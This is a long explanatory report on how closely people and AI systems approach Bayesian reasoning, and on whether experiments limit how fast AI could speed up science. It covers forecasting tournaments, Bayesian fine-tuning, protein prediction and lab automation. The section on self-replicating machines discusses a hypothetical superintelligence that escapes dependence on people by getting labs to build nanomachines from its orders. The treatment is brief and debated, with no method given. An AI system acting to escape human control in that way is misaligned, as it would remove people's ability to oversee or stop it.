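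By 2026, predicting the structures of single proteins had become routine, and researchers had largely moved on to predicting how proteins fit together with each other and with other molecules. The Scientist reports that a group including Google DeepMind and Nvidia has added almost two million high-confidence predictions of protein complexes to the public AlphaFold database. In May, the research organisation Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, which builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. It also released an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures. Biohub says that proteins it designed with ESMFold2 bound to five medically important targets in laboratory tests.

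The tasks at CASP17, whose results came out in Rome in November, included predicting complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA, predicting immune complexes, and estimating how reliable a prediction is. According to Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a Chinese team took several first places with a system that runs multiple prediction programs in parallel and selects among their answers.

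General-purpose AI systems still depend on databases of protein sequences and structures. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, tested whether coding agents could predict protein structures under fixed time limits. The agents did reasonably well with access to such databases and much worse without it. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

Drug design is short of data. The Protein Data Bank now holds over 200,000 structures, but perhaps only 10,000 show a protein bound to a drug-like molecule. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes a project in which five pharmaceutical companies used 20,167 of their confidential structures to train OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold's latest version. The retrained model made highly accurate predictions for more than half of 1,056 test structures, compared with about a third for the same model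 without the extra data. The work has not yet passed peer review, and outsiders cannot freely test the model. If the result holds up, the companies improved predictions by adding data to an existing method, whereas AlphaFold 2 did so mainly by making better use of data that was already public.

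## How close people and AI systems come to the Bayesian answer

Psychologists can set problems that Bayes' theorem answers exactly and compare people's answers with the correct ones, but nobody can measure how much of the available evidence scientists as a whole leave unused.

### Chips in a bag

In the 1960s the American psychologist Ward Edwards described two bags to his subjects. One held 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other held 300 red and 700 blue. He told them that someone had picked a bag at random and drawn twelve chips, replacing each before drawing the next, and that eight were red and four were blue. He then asked how likely it was that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

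Each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The odds are therefore (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. Most people answered between 70% and 80%, although a single red chip would justify 70%. The draws provide 4.9 bits of evidence, and the typical answers reflect between 1.2 and 2. Edwards called this *conservatism*. He estimated that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as a single observation should.

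In 1973 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported what looks like the opposite mistake. They told one group of people that a set of personality sketches came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group that it came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same sketches and estimated the chance that each person was an engineer. The prior odds were 5.4 times as high in the second group, so if the right answer for a sketch was 50% in the first group, it was 84% in the second. The average answers were 50% and 55%. People used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch, but answered about 50% when they were given a sketch with no useful information. This is *base-rate neglect*, the error that Gigerenzer's gynaecologists made with the mammogram.

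Tversky and Dale Griffin proposed in 1992 that people make both mistakes because they focus on how striking the evidence looks and give too little weight to how much of it there is. Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time when spun, but you don't know which side. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in seventeen both leave heads ahead by three, so both justify 77% confidence that the coin favours heads. Griffin and Tversky's subjects gave about 85% in the first case and 60% in the second. The proposal would explain why people underreacted to Edwards's twelve chips, which looked like a weak majority, and overreacted to a vivid sketch of a person.

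Other explanations attribute the error to how people produce a number. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) describes two. In one, people hold consistent probabilities, but random noise distorts what they report. In the other, the *Bayesian sampler*, a person imagines a few cases, counts how many turn out a certain way, and combines the count with a mild prior centred on 50%. If she imagines three cases, each with a 97% chance of being the red bag, and her prior treats every probability as equally likely, her average report is (2.9 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 78%, which is close to what Edwards found. If the sampler explanation is right, his subjects were reasonably correcting for a very small mental sample.

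Some of the subjects may also have doubted that the draws were random. This doubt can't explain much by itself, because 73% would be the right answer only for someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the chips had nothing to do with the bag.

### Forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which teams estimated the probabilities of hundreds of political and economic events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. Its leaders, including the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, randomly assigned some volunteers to a course in probability. The course took less than an hour and lowered the average squared error of their forecasts by 6% to 11% in each of the four years.

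Each year the project moved its most accurate 2% into separate teams and called them *superforecasters*. About 70% kept their rank the following year, whereas most would have dropped back if luck had put them there. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 finding by Mellers and colleagues that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

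Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found in 2020 that accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, while inaccurate ones made rare, large changes or merely confirmed their earlier number. Bayes' theorem requires small steps when most news is weak evidence. Half a bit of evidence moves a forecast of 60% only to 68%. Superforecasters' numbers were precise enough for such steps to matter. Rounding them to the nearest five percentage points made them less accurate, whereas rounding ordinary forecasters' numbers even to the nearest twenty barely reduced their accuracy. Tetlock reports that few superforecasters worked through the theorem explicitly.

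The project gained more accuracy by combining forecasts. It averaged them and then moved the average further from 50%, by an amount it had estimated from earlier questions. This can help because a group can hold more evidence than any one member's forecast reflects. Suppose ten people start at even odds, and each has one bit of evidence for the same event, independent of the others' evidence. Each person forecasts 67%, so the average is also 67%, but the ten bits together justify 99.9%. Real forecasters share most of their news, so the correct adjustment is much smaller.

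Forecasting tournaments show that some people get far more out of public information than others, which sets a minimum on how much most people miss. The tournaments can't show how much the superforecasters miss, because nobody knows the ideal probability of an election result given everything in the newspapers.

### AI systems in the same tournaments

In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a set of questions that the institute keeps renewing. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times, other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and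 fourth. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI systems took the first two places.

Parity here means that the institute could not tell the two apart statistically, so there could still be a modest difference between them. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches and doubts that they prove AI systems equal people. A year earlier, he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close.

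Some of the systems' owners have also made money. FutureSearch, whose system came fifth, earned about 6% on $100,000 in a prediction market over the summer. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second return is much larger but is weaker evidence, because it was the sixth-best in that market's history, and when many people trade, a few will make enormous returns by luck.

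The Preseen forecaster thinks the systems' judgment is generally worse than a person's, but they can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. Developers can also give a system only the information available on some past date, see how it would have forecast, and adjust it, which is impossible with people. The systems still sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident in their reasoning. They may therefore be winning because they collect more evidence, rather than because they weigh it better, and a tournament score doesn't separate the two.

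Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists abilities that AI systems have yet to demonstrate. One is conditional forecasting, such as estimating the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these forecasts than on ordinary questions. Experts there expect gradual improvement. They would not guess how the systems now compare with an average intelligent person, but thought them still worse than the top superforecasters. Policymakers usually want to know what effect a Democratic victory would have, which is even harder to predict. Even a perfect conditional forecast would not show this, because fear of a recession might both help the Democrats win and cause the crash.

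### Why science asks for overwhelming evidence

Yudkowsky argues in *Science Isn’t Strict Enough* that the rules of science, as usually taught, exist because scientists cannot be relied on to weigh evidence. Probability theory gives an exact answer however little evidence there is. In his version of the screening problem the answer is 7.5%, and a doctor may not round it down to "no" because the test is inconclusive, or up to "yes" to be cautious. Under the rules of science, she may believe what she likes until a decisive experiment, and must then accept the result. An ideal reasoner would often have reached the same conclusion earlier, from evidence well short of proof.

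Yudkowsky accepts that there is a good reason for the rules of scientific method. Bayesian reasoning from weak evidence is like a long calculation, in which one error can make the answer wrong by any amount. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of error, there is only a 37% chance that the whole chain is sound. A decisive experiment corrects such errors, at worst after a few wasted decades. One commenter added that it is easier to remember whether a claim is proven, refuted or open than to keep track of its probability. Another objected that Yudkowsky was criticising a textbook picture of science, and that working scientists spend years as apprentices learning which hypotheses are worth testing, although no rule of method requires it.

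Another reason for high standards of evidence, apart from distrust, is that people start with different priors. A colleague who starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 needs about ten more bits of evidence to reach the same confidence as one who starts at even odds. A community that wants its members to agree therefore has to wait for enough evidence to convince the more doubtful ones, even if all of them update perfectly.

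Also, only some sciences require more evidence than an ideal reasoner would need. Particle physicists announce a discovery when chance alone would produce so strong a signal about once in 3.5 million trials. Psychologists and many medical researchers have traditionally accepted one in 20. In 2018 Daniel Benjamin and colleagues calculated that a result just inside that threshold multiplies the odds of a real effect by only 2.5 to 3.4 under reasonable assumptions. That is less than two bits of evidence, compared with 3.3 from a positive mammogram. If the odds of a real effect were 1 to 10 beforehand, they are no better than about 1 to 3 afterwards. For a surprising hypothesis, the one-in-20 threshold therefore requires much less evidence than Bayes' theorem does. Benjamin and colleagues proposed a threshold of one in 200, which corresponds to a factor of about 14 to 26.

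### Replication and preregistration

Even the one-in-20 rule works only if researchers decide in advance how to analyse their data. In 2011, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated experiments with no real effect. The simulated researchers could choose between two outcome measures, add more subjects after looking at the results, adjust for gender, and drop one of three conditions. When they could do all four, 61% of the experiments produced a "significant" result instead of 5%.

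In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, published repeats of 100 psychology experiments. Of the original experiments, 97 had reported significant results, and about 36% of those were significant again. The effects in the repeats were on average half as large. A failed repeat does not prove that the original was wrong, since the repeat may have used different kinds of people or missed a real effect by chance. But selective analysis and publication of the originals would produce this pattern of smaller effects in the repeats.

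A second project, led by Colin Camerer, repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 of them (62%) replicated. Before the results came in, other researchers traded shares in which experiments would replicate, and the average price implied a rate of 63%. The prices also separated the successful experiments from the failed ones well. This supports Yudkowsky, because the published papers contained enough information for outsiders to judge which findings to doubt, and the journals' rules had not used it.

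*Preregistration* requires researchers to publish their hypothesis and method of analysis before they see the data. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 found a significant benefit in their main outcome, compared with two of 25 later trials. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 96% of standard psychology papers confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of *registered reports*, which journals accept or reject before anyone knows the results.

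Neither comparison is an experiment. Treatments for heart disease had improved by 2000, which made further benefits harder to find, and psychologists may choose registered reports for their riskier ideas. In the most direct test of stricter methods, a team reported in 2023 that 16 new findings, obtained with large samples and preregistered tests, had replicated almost perfectly. The journal retracted the paper the next year, partly because the team had wrongly claimed to have preregistered all its analyses.

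An ideal reasoner who saw every measurement and every analysis would gain nothing from preregistration, since the probability of the data under a hypothesis does not depend on when someone wrote the hypothesis down. But journal readers see only what researchers chose to report. They must consider how the results were selected, just as the contestant in the Monty Hall puzzle must consider how the host chose which door to open. A more capable reader could allow for this selection better than most scientists do, but could not recover the unreported results. The case for relaxing rules such as preregistration is therefore strongest for a reasoner who has the complete records.

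### Teaching a language model to update

Researchers can check directly whether an AI system's probabilities obey the rules of probability. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, 1,451 people each gave 78 probabilities for Joe Biden or Donald Trump winning various states and combinations of states. Many rated a combination as more probable than one of its parts, or even than both parts, which the rules of probability don't allow. In November 2025, Imannezhad and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5, using the profiles of 553 of the participants. The model sometimes rated a combination above one of its parts but never above both, and its probabilities for an event and its opposite almost always added up to 100%. Its training data presumably included the election result, so the questions tested only whether its answers were consistent with one another.

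Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested updating directly in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A simulated traveller chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, length, number of stops and price. An assistant recommends a flight, learns which one the traveller wanted, and tries again with three new flights, for five rounds. The traveller has one of 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' theorem exactly. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights, on which random guessing would score 33%.

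| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 45% | 58% |
| Gemma 2, trained on the right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2, trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

The untrained Gemma did not improve over four further rounds. People improved by eight points, compared with 23 for the Bayesian program, though they faced 48 of the 624 travellers. Gemma learned more from copying the program's guesses than from copying the right answers, although many of the guesses were wrong. A plausible reason is that the right answer in an early round depends on preferences the assistant has had no chance to learn, while the program's guess depends only on what the program has seen.

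The skill carried over to tasks the models had not been trained on. Gemma's accuracy after five rounds rose from 37% to 66% in choosing hotels and from 54% to 73% in choosing real products from an online shop. When 500 real people took the traveller's place, the trained models did better than the Bayesian program. The program's updating was exact, but its likelihoods were wrong because they were based on the assumption that people's choices would always match their stated preferences, and some choices did not.

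A follow-up study, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), examined the same models and found that the Gemma trained on the program's guesses agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on right answers. Its mistakes were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the third choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model. Shuffling the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either model.

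Tsvilodub and colleagues could read approximate beliefs about the traveller from the middle layers of both networks, and more accurately from the one trained on guesses. Information can be present in a network without affecting what it does, so they also altered these beliefs to see whether the recommendations changed. They did, but only in part, and no single layer was responsible. Transplanting beliefs from the better model into the worse one closed some of the gap between them. But how accurately the researchers could read a model's beliefs did not predict how closely its choices matched the program's. The evidence for Bayesian calculation inside the network is therefore weaker than the evidence from its behaviour. These are also small models from 2024, and neither study tried the method on the much larger ones companies now sell.

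### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers disagree about whether this *in-context learning* is Bayesian updating.

The argument that language models come close to the Bayesian answer is based on how they are trained. A model learns by predicting the next word in texts about countless subjects, with a logarithmic penalty for its errors. The predictor with the lowest average penalty would use the text so far to infer what kind of text it is reading, and weight its predictions by the posterior probability of each kind. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* points out that such a predictor also adapts to new tasks as fast as possible on average, which resembles in-context learning. In experiments on simple problems, the methods that networks learn to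 apply to their prompts approach Bayesian estimates as the networks get larger.

The argument against it is that real language models only partly pass two tests that *Everything Is Prediction* describes. If the examples are interchangeable, like tosses of one coin, a Bayesian's prediction cannot depend on their order, but the order affects the models' answers. A Bayesian also cannot expect further evidence to move her probability in a particular direction. For instance, the doctor's probability of 1% before the mammogram is exactly the average of her possible probabilities afterwards: 9.2% following a positive result, which happens 9.8% of the time, and 0.1% otherwise. A sequence of beliefs with this property is called a *martingale*.

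Both sides can be right, because the first argument is about the best possible predictor and the tests are of actual models. Order also carries information in ordinary text, so a model that treats the last example as more relevant than the first might be updating correctly from a prior that suits books and websites. But it would then be answering a different question from the one the user meant.

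TabPFN is a clearer case because its developers chose the prior. It is a neural network that fills in missing entries in tables, such as which patients in a hospital's records have a disease. Noah Hollmann and colleagues wrote a program that generates tables with random causes, effects and noise. They generated millions of these tables, hid some of the entries, and trained the network to predict them, using the logarithmic score to grade its predictions. Because that score is strictly proper, a network gets the best expected score only by giving the exact posterior probabilities of a reasoner whose prior is the table-generating program. TabPFN approximates these probabilities for a new table in one pass, so nearly all the computing happens during training.

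TabPFN's developers reported in *Nature* in 2025 that, on classification problems with up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest rival methods tuned for four hours. A version released in November 2025 handles 50,000 rows. Bayesian updating can thus be both fast and accurate once the network has been trained, but accuracy isn't guaranteed on tables unlike the synthetic ones used in training.

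### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A system can also predict extremely well but learn something different from what a physicist would. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter network to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions, even in solar systems it had not seen.

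They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Someone who had worked out Newton's law from the orbits should need few examples, because the force follows from the masses and the distance. The network's predictions were poor. When a program searched for a formula that matched them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One formula contained a cosine of a cosine of a mass and did not include distance. The same program found the correct law from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

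The comparison put the network at some disadvantage. The force on a light planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its orbit hardly depends on that mass, so an observer who sees only positions would have to infer the mass from the star's slight wobble. Jupiter moves the Sun by about 0.005 times the Earth–Sun distance, and the positions given to the network were recorded in steps nearly three times that size. This may explain why the forces had the wrong size, but it doesn't explain why the formulas treated distance so strangely.

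Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks made legal moves at least about 90% of the time, but they had learned little beyond what the training required. When they had to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong in ways that left the same moves legal.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit result to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours, and learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network still did not consistently arrive at Newton's law. When it was given 100 earlier positions, its internal values matched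 the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, as if it were using Johannes Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, which came decades before Newton explained them. The values matched the gravitational force almost perfectly when the network was given only two positions.

The network with the longer record made better predictions because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. For one planet circling one star, Newton's law implies Kepler's ellipses, so the orbits provide almost no evidence for one description over the other. Newton's law differs in also covering falling apples and tides, but the network had no data on those. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the test of further training on forces, so their network may contain the right quantities and still fail to use them on a new task. They knew to limit the network to two positions because they already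 had Newton's law, under which a planet's present position and velocity determine where it goes next.

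## Whether experiments limit the pace of discovery

A reasoner who analysed every result correctly and always knew which experiment to run next would still have to wait for experiments to finish. How much faster she could make discoveries than people do depends on how much research time goes to waiting and how much of that waiting she could avoid.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a project takes ten years, and the researchers spend eight of them waiting for experiments and two thinking. If a better reasoner did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take eight years, so she would speed it up only 1.25 times. If her better choices also cut the wait for experiments to a tenth, the project would take 0.8 years, which is 12.5 times faster.

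Let w be the share of the time that goes on waiting, k the factor by which the waiting shrinks, and s the factor by which the thinking speeds up. Then

speed-up = 1 / (w/k + (1 − w)/s)

Computer engineers know the case k = 1 as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 applied the same reasoning to computers with several processors. When thinking takes no time, the formula reduces to k/w.

| Share of time spent waiting | Waiting unchanged | Cut to a half | Cut to a tenth | Cut to a hundredth |
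|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 20 | 200 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 125 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 2.1 | 10.5 | 105 |

If one person thinks waiting takes up 50% of the time and another thinks 95%, their estimates of the speed-up differ by less than a factor of two. But if one expects the waiting to halve and the other expects it to fall to a hundredth of its current length, their estimates differ by a factor of 50. Most of the argument about AI and the pace of science is therefore about k, the factor by which waiting shrinks.

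A single delay that nobody can shorten limits the overall speed-up. If one of the eight years is a safety trial of fixed length, cutting the other seven tenfold leaves 1.7 years, a speed-up of 5.9 times. Even eliminating those seven years would give a speed-up of at most ten times.

Doing fewer tests also doesn't always mean less waiting. The chemist who tested one temperature at a time needed ten tests to find where her compound breaks down, so if each test takes a month, she waits ten months. With enough ovens, she could test 999 temperatures at once and finish in one month. Or she could test 31 temperatures, which divide the range into 32 parts, and then 31 more within the right part, which takes 62 tests and two months. A laboratory with plenty of equipment can finish sooner by running more tests at once instead of using each result to choose the next test, but it still has to wait for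 at least one round.

### Cells, patients and colliders

In *Thinkism*, an essay on The Technium, *Wired*'s founding executive editor Kevin Kelly argues against people who expect a superhuman AI to transform the world within days. In one scenario he quotes, the AI works out how proteins fold in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories that make proteins, and two days later receives a set that assembles itself into nanotechnology. Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems. He argues that progress would be slower because nobody could learn how cells age by reading everything published about them, when most of the data needed do not exist yet. Cells live at their own pace, and physicists have to build a collider to learn more about subatomic particles. In his view, a fast simulation doesn't remove the wait, because someone has to check it against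 the real thing, which runs at its usual speed.

AlphaFold 2 has since done much of the first step in that scenario, mainly using measurements that biologists already had, so Kelly probably underestimated how much can be inferred from existing data. The rest of the scenario has not happened. Kelly also expects AI to speed up discovery, and hopes the speedup will be significant, so he disagrees with his opponents less than his title suggests.

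His examples involve several kinds of delay. The gut bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions. A single cell needs roughly 25 divisions, or a little over eight hours, to become a visible colony, and thinking harder will not speed that up. But a biologist can sometimes switch to *Vibrio natriegens*, a marine bacterium that divides in about ten minutes, or use extracts from broken cells and skip the growth step. The physical limit applies to one procedure, and a quicker procedure may answer the same question.

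Medical trials can be slow because researchers have to wait for patients to fall ill. Suppose a trial of a heart drug has to record 200 heart attacks to give a clear answer, among people who have a 2% risk each year. It needs about 10,000 patient-years, which could mean 2,000 patients for five years or 10,000 patients for one. With enough money and organisation, researchers can therefore finish four years sooner by recruiting more patients. But if the drug takes three years to have any effect, a one-year trial would miss it however many people took part.

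Doctors can also shorten a trial with a *surrogate measure*, something that changes early and predicts the outcome they care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. This is safe only if the treatment affects the outcome entirely through the surrogate. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in an American trial two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate compared with a placebo. Someone who understood the heart better might have chosen a better surrogate, but she would still have needed evidence that it could be trusted.

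Moderna's covid vaccine shows how much of a delay can be institutional. The company settled the design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Vaccines usually take many years, and the company and regulators saved most of that time by overlapping the stages of testing and by making doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The remaining delay was largely physical, because volunteers had their second dose four weeks after the first and researchers had to wait until enough of the 30,000 people in the main trial caught the disease. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time between the genome's publication and authorisation, and the two-day design itself drew on years of earlier experiments with related viruses.

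Physicists often have to wait for rare events. A collider that produces a certain particle once a week takes about two years to produce a hundred. Better design can raise the rate at which an instrument gathers evidence. AI has proposed changes to LIGO, the American observatory that detects gravitational waves, and a physicist there told Quanta Magazine that it would have been 10% to 15% more sensitive if it had used those ideas from the start. If that means it could have detected the same events 10% to 15% farther away, it would have covered 33% to 52% more space, and three years of observing would have yielded about as many detections as four to four and a half years at the original sensitivity. That is a useful gain for a project that thousands of people had thought about for decades, but it is far less than tenfold.

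### How far the waiting can shrink

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect real-world conditions to keep limiting the pace of progress. As Narayanan summarizes it, AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption would slow its improvement. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the process they have in mind as a loop between research and everyday use that plays out over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place many of the limits on AI outside the AI systems themselves, so more capable systems would face them too.

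Their example is the self-driving car, which took decades. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation showed in 2016 why some of the testing is slow. American road accidents killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Ten thousand cars would need about six and a half weeks, but a city has good reason not to allow that many unproven cars on its streets. A major change to the software could also make some of the old mileage irrelevant. Engineers can learn sooner from near misses, or from simulated traffic if the simulation includes whatever causes real accidents.

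This argument is strongest for products that people have to use in their daily lives, and weaker for a laboratory studying atoms, where the next experiment can begin without anyone adopting anything.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, finds it implausible that a superhuman AI would transform everything at once, and just as implausible that "better-than-human intelligence will add very little". Economists ask how much more a farm produces if it hires another worker while its land stays the same. Amodei suggests similarly asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and over what period, when experiments, data and people's cooperation stay scarce.

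He thinks greater intelligence would speed up biology a great deal. A small number of discoveries account for much of the field's progress, and people could have made some of them earlier. For example, biologists had known of the bacterial sequences called CRISPR since the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn them into a tool for editing genes. He also pictures AI designing and directing experiments as a biologist does, as well as analyzing the results. On this basis, he predicts that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

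If 80% of the time in biological research is spent waiting, a tenfold speed-up requires cutting that waiting at least eightfold, even if thinking takes no time. CRISPR gives some support for a figure like that, since the missing idea delayed it by more years than the experiments did. But he chose the example knowing how it turned out, and one famous delay doesn't show how many equally long delays could not have been avoided by a clever idea.

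Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one objects that he seems to imagine a million AIs staying slightly smarter than the smartest people for five to ten years, and sees no reason for progress to stop there. In a footnote on this point, Amodei says that AI will probably help build better AI, but that diminishing returns to intelligence will make the effect smaller than people imagine.

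In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for the more radical view that a superintelligence could do more with fewer tests. In the earlier comparison of three reasoners, the middle one needed 2.4 times as much data as the perfect reasoner, and the slowest needed 100 times as much. A project that was 80% waiting would therefore speed up threefold or 125 times, depending on which one she replaced. She might do better than either figure by inventing a more informative test, which the comparison leaves out, and worse if the last stage is a trial of fixed length.

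### Building something that nobody has built

The dispute is sharpest over self-replicating machines the size of molecules. Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligence with internet access could get such machines built, and would then no longer depend on people. titotal, in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, is sceptical, and suspects that Yudkowsky invented the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to make the idea more vivid. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that the work would require focused physical research and the involvement of leading human-run laboratories.

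The technical reason for iteration is that chemistry is hard to calculate. To predict whether two parts will bond, a designer has to calculate what their electrons do. With known methods, the time an exact calculation takes grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Common approximations are much faster, taking eight or sixteen times as long when the size of the problem doubles. But their errors can be larger than the small energy differences that decide whether a reaction happens, so the designer has to run the experiment.

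Small errors also add up. Suppose a machine has 100 new parts, each with a 95% chance of working as designed. The chance that they all work on the first attempt is about 0.6%. If better predictions raise each part's chance to 99.9%, the chance that they all work rises to about 90%. A reasoner with a much better understanding of chemistry might therefore need one attempt where people would need many.

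Even if each part has only a 95% chance of working, the designer can also get a working machine by testing all the parts separately. She should expect about five of the 100 parts to fail in the first round. If she redesigns the failed parts and each new version again has a 95% chance of working, the probability that all 100 parts work is 78% after the second round and 99% after the third. The number of rounds therefore depends heavily on whether she can test the parts before she has the machine. This may be difficult for molecular machines, because the tools for making the parts might be molecular machines themselves.

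People who find Yudkowsky's scenario plausible reply that nobody has proved that better approximations are impossible, and that the failures of human chemists don't show where a superintelligence would fail. They add that it could work around gaps in its knowledge by using large, stiff parts that move slowly. These are less likely to form or break bonds by accident, so calculations that take less computing power can describe them. The sceptics accept some of this, but point out that someone has to check a new approximation against measurements, and that the first factory has to be made with tools that already exist.

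The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the scenario includes laboratories that fill the AI's orders for DNA or proteins. Their disagreement is about how many orders the AI would have to place, and no calculation has settled that so far.

### DNA and proteins

Since late 2025, several groups have let AI systems direct real experiments, but few measured how many experiments the AI saved.

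OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 proposed changes meant to improve a standard way of cloning DNA, in which biologists join two pieces of DNA and then get bacteria to take up the result. The baseline was the usual protocol for a commercial kit. For the joining step, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variants in each of five rounds, 44 in total. Scientists tested them, counted the bacterial colonies and put the best results into the next prompt. For the uptake step, GPT-5 proposed 13 variants in a single round.

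In three repeat experiments, the best combination yielded 79 times as many correct clones as the baseline from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain came from the single round, in which GPT-5 suggested spinning the bacteria down, removing half the liquid and mixing them back into the rest. That change alone raised the yield 36-fold. The five rounds on the joining step produced a 2.6-fold gain, using two proteins that OpenAI believes nobody had combined in a laboratory method before. Either protein alone made the reaction worse than the baseline. OpenAI doesn't expect this method to replace the simpler standard one for most purposes.

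Each round took one or two days, so five rounds needed at least five days of laboratory time however fast GPT-5 was. The first screen measured each variant only once, so the highest scores were probably due in part to luck. When the scientists retested the top eight variants, many scored lower. OpenAI and its partner checked the results themselves, and they didn't have a team of biologists attempt the same task with the same number of tests. The 79-fold gain therefore shows that GPT-5 improved a protocol, but not whether it needed fewer experiments than a good biologist would.

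A second project ran far more tests. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein without living cells. *GPT-5 reduces cell-free protein synthesis costs by 40%* reports that the system tried over 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, when the researchers tried twelve other proteins, a common detection method found only six of them. A unit conversion error filled one plate with only two sugars. People still had to improve the protocols and handle the reagents.

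This system was fast because it ran tests in parallel, like the chemist with 999 ovens, with about 62 mixtures on each plate. It is good evidence that robots can shorten the wait for results, but weak evidence that an AI can manage with less data.

A reasoner can skip an experiment when she can reliably predict its result. OpenAI tested this ability using unpublished laboratory records, asking models to link a change in a protocol to its outcome. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* reports scores of 63.2% for OpenAI's specialised biology model and 55.8% for GPT-5.5. A model at that level can help decide which experiments to try first, but it can't replace them.

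### Lasers and atoms

Physics experiments suit AI control better, because many finish in a fraction of a second and a computer can set every input. At Yale University, Anthropic's Claude controls the laser pulses a team fires at a rubidium atom and collects the data, to learn how a pulse's shape changes its effect. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that one night of this can accomplish as much as a week of human work.

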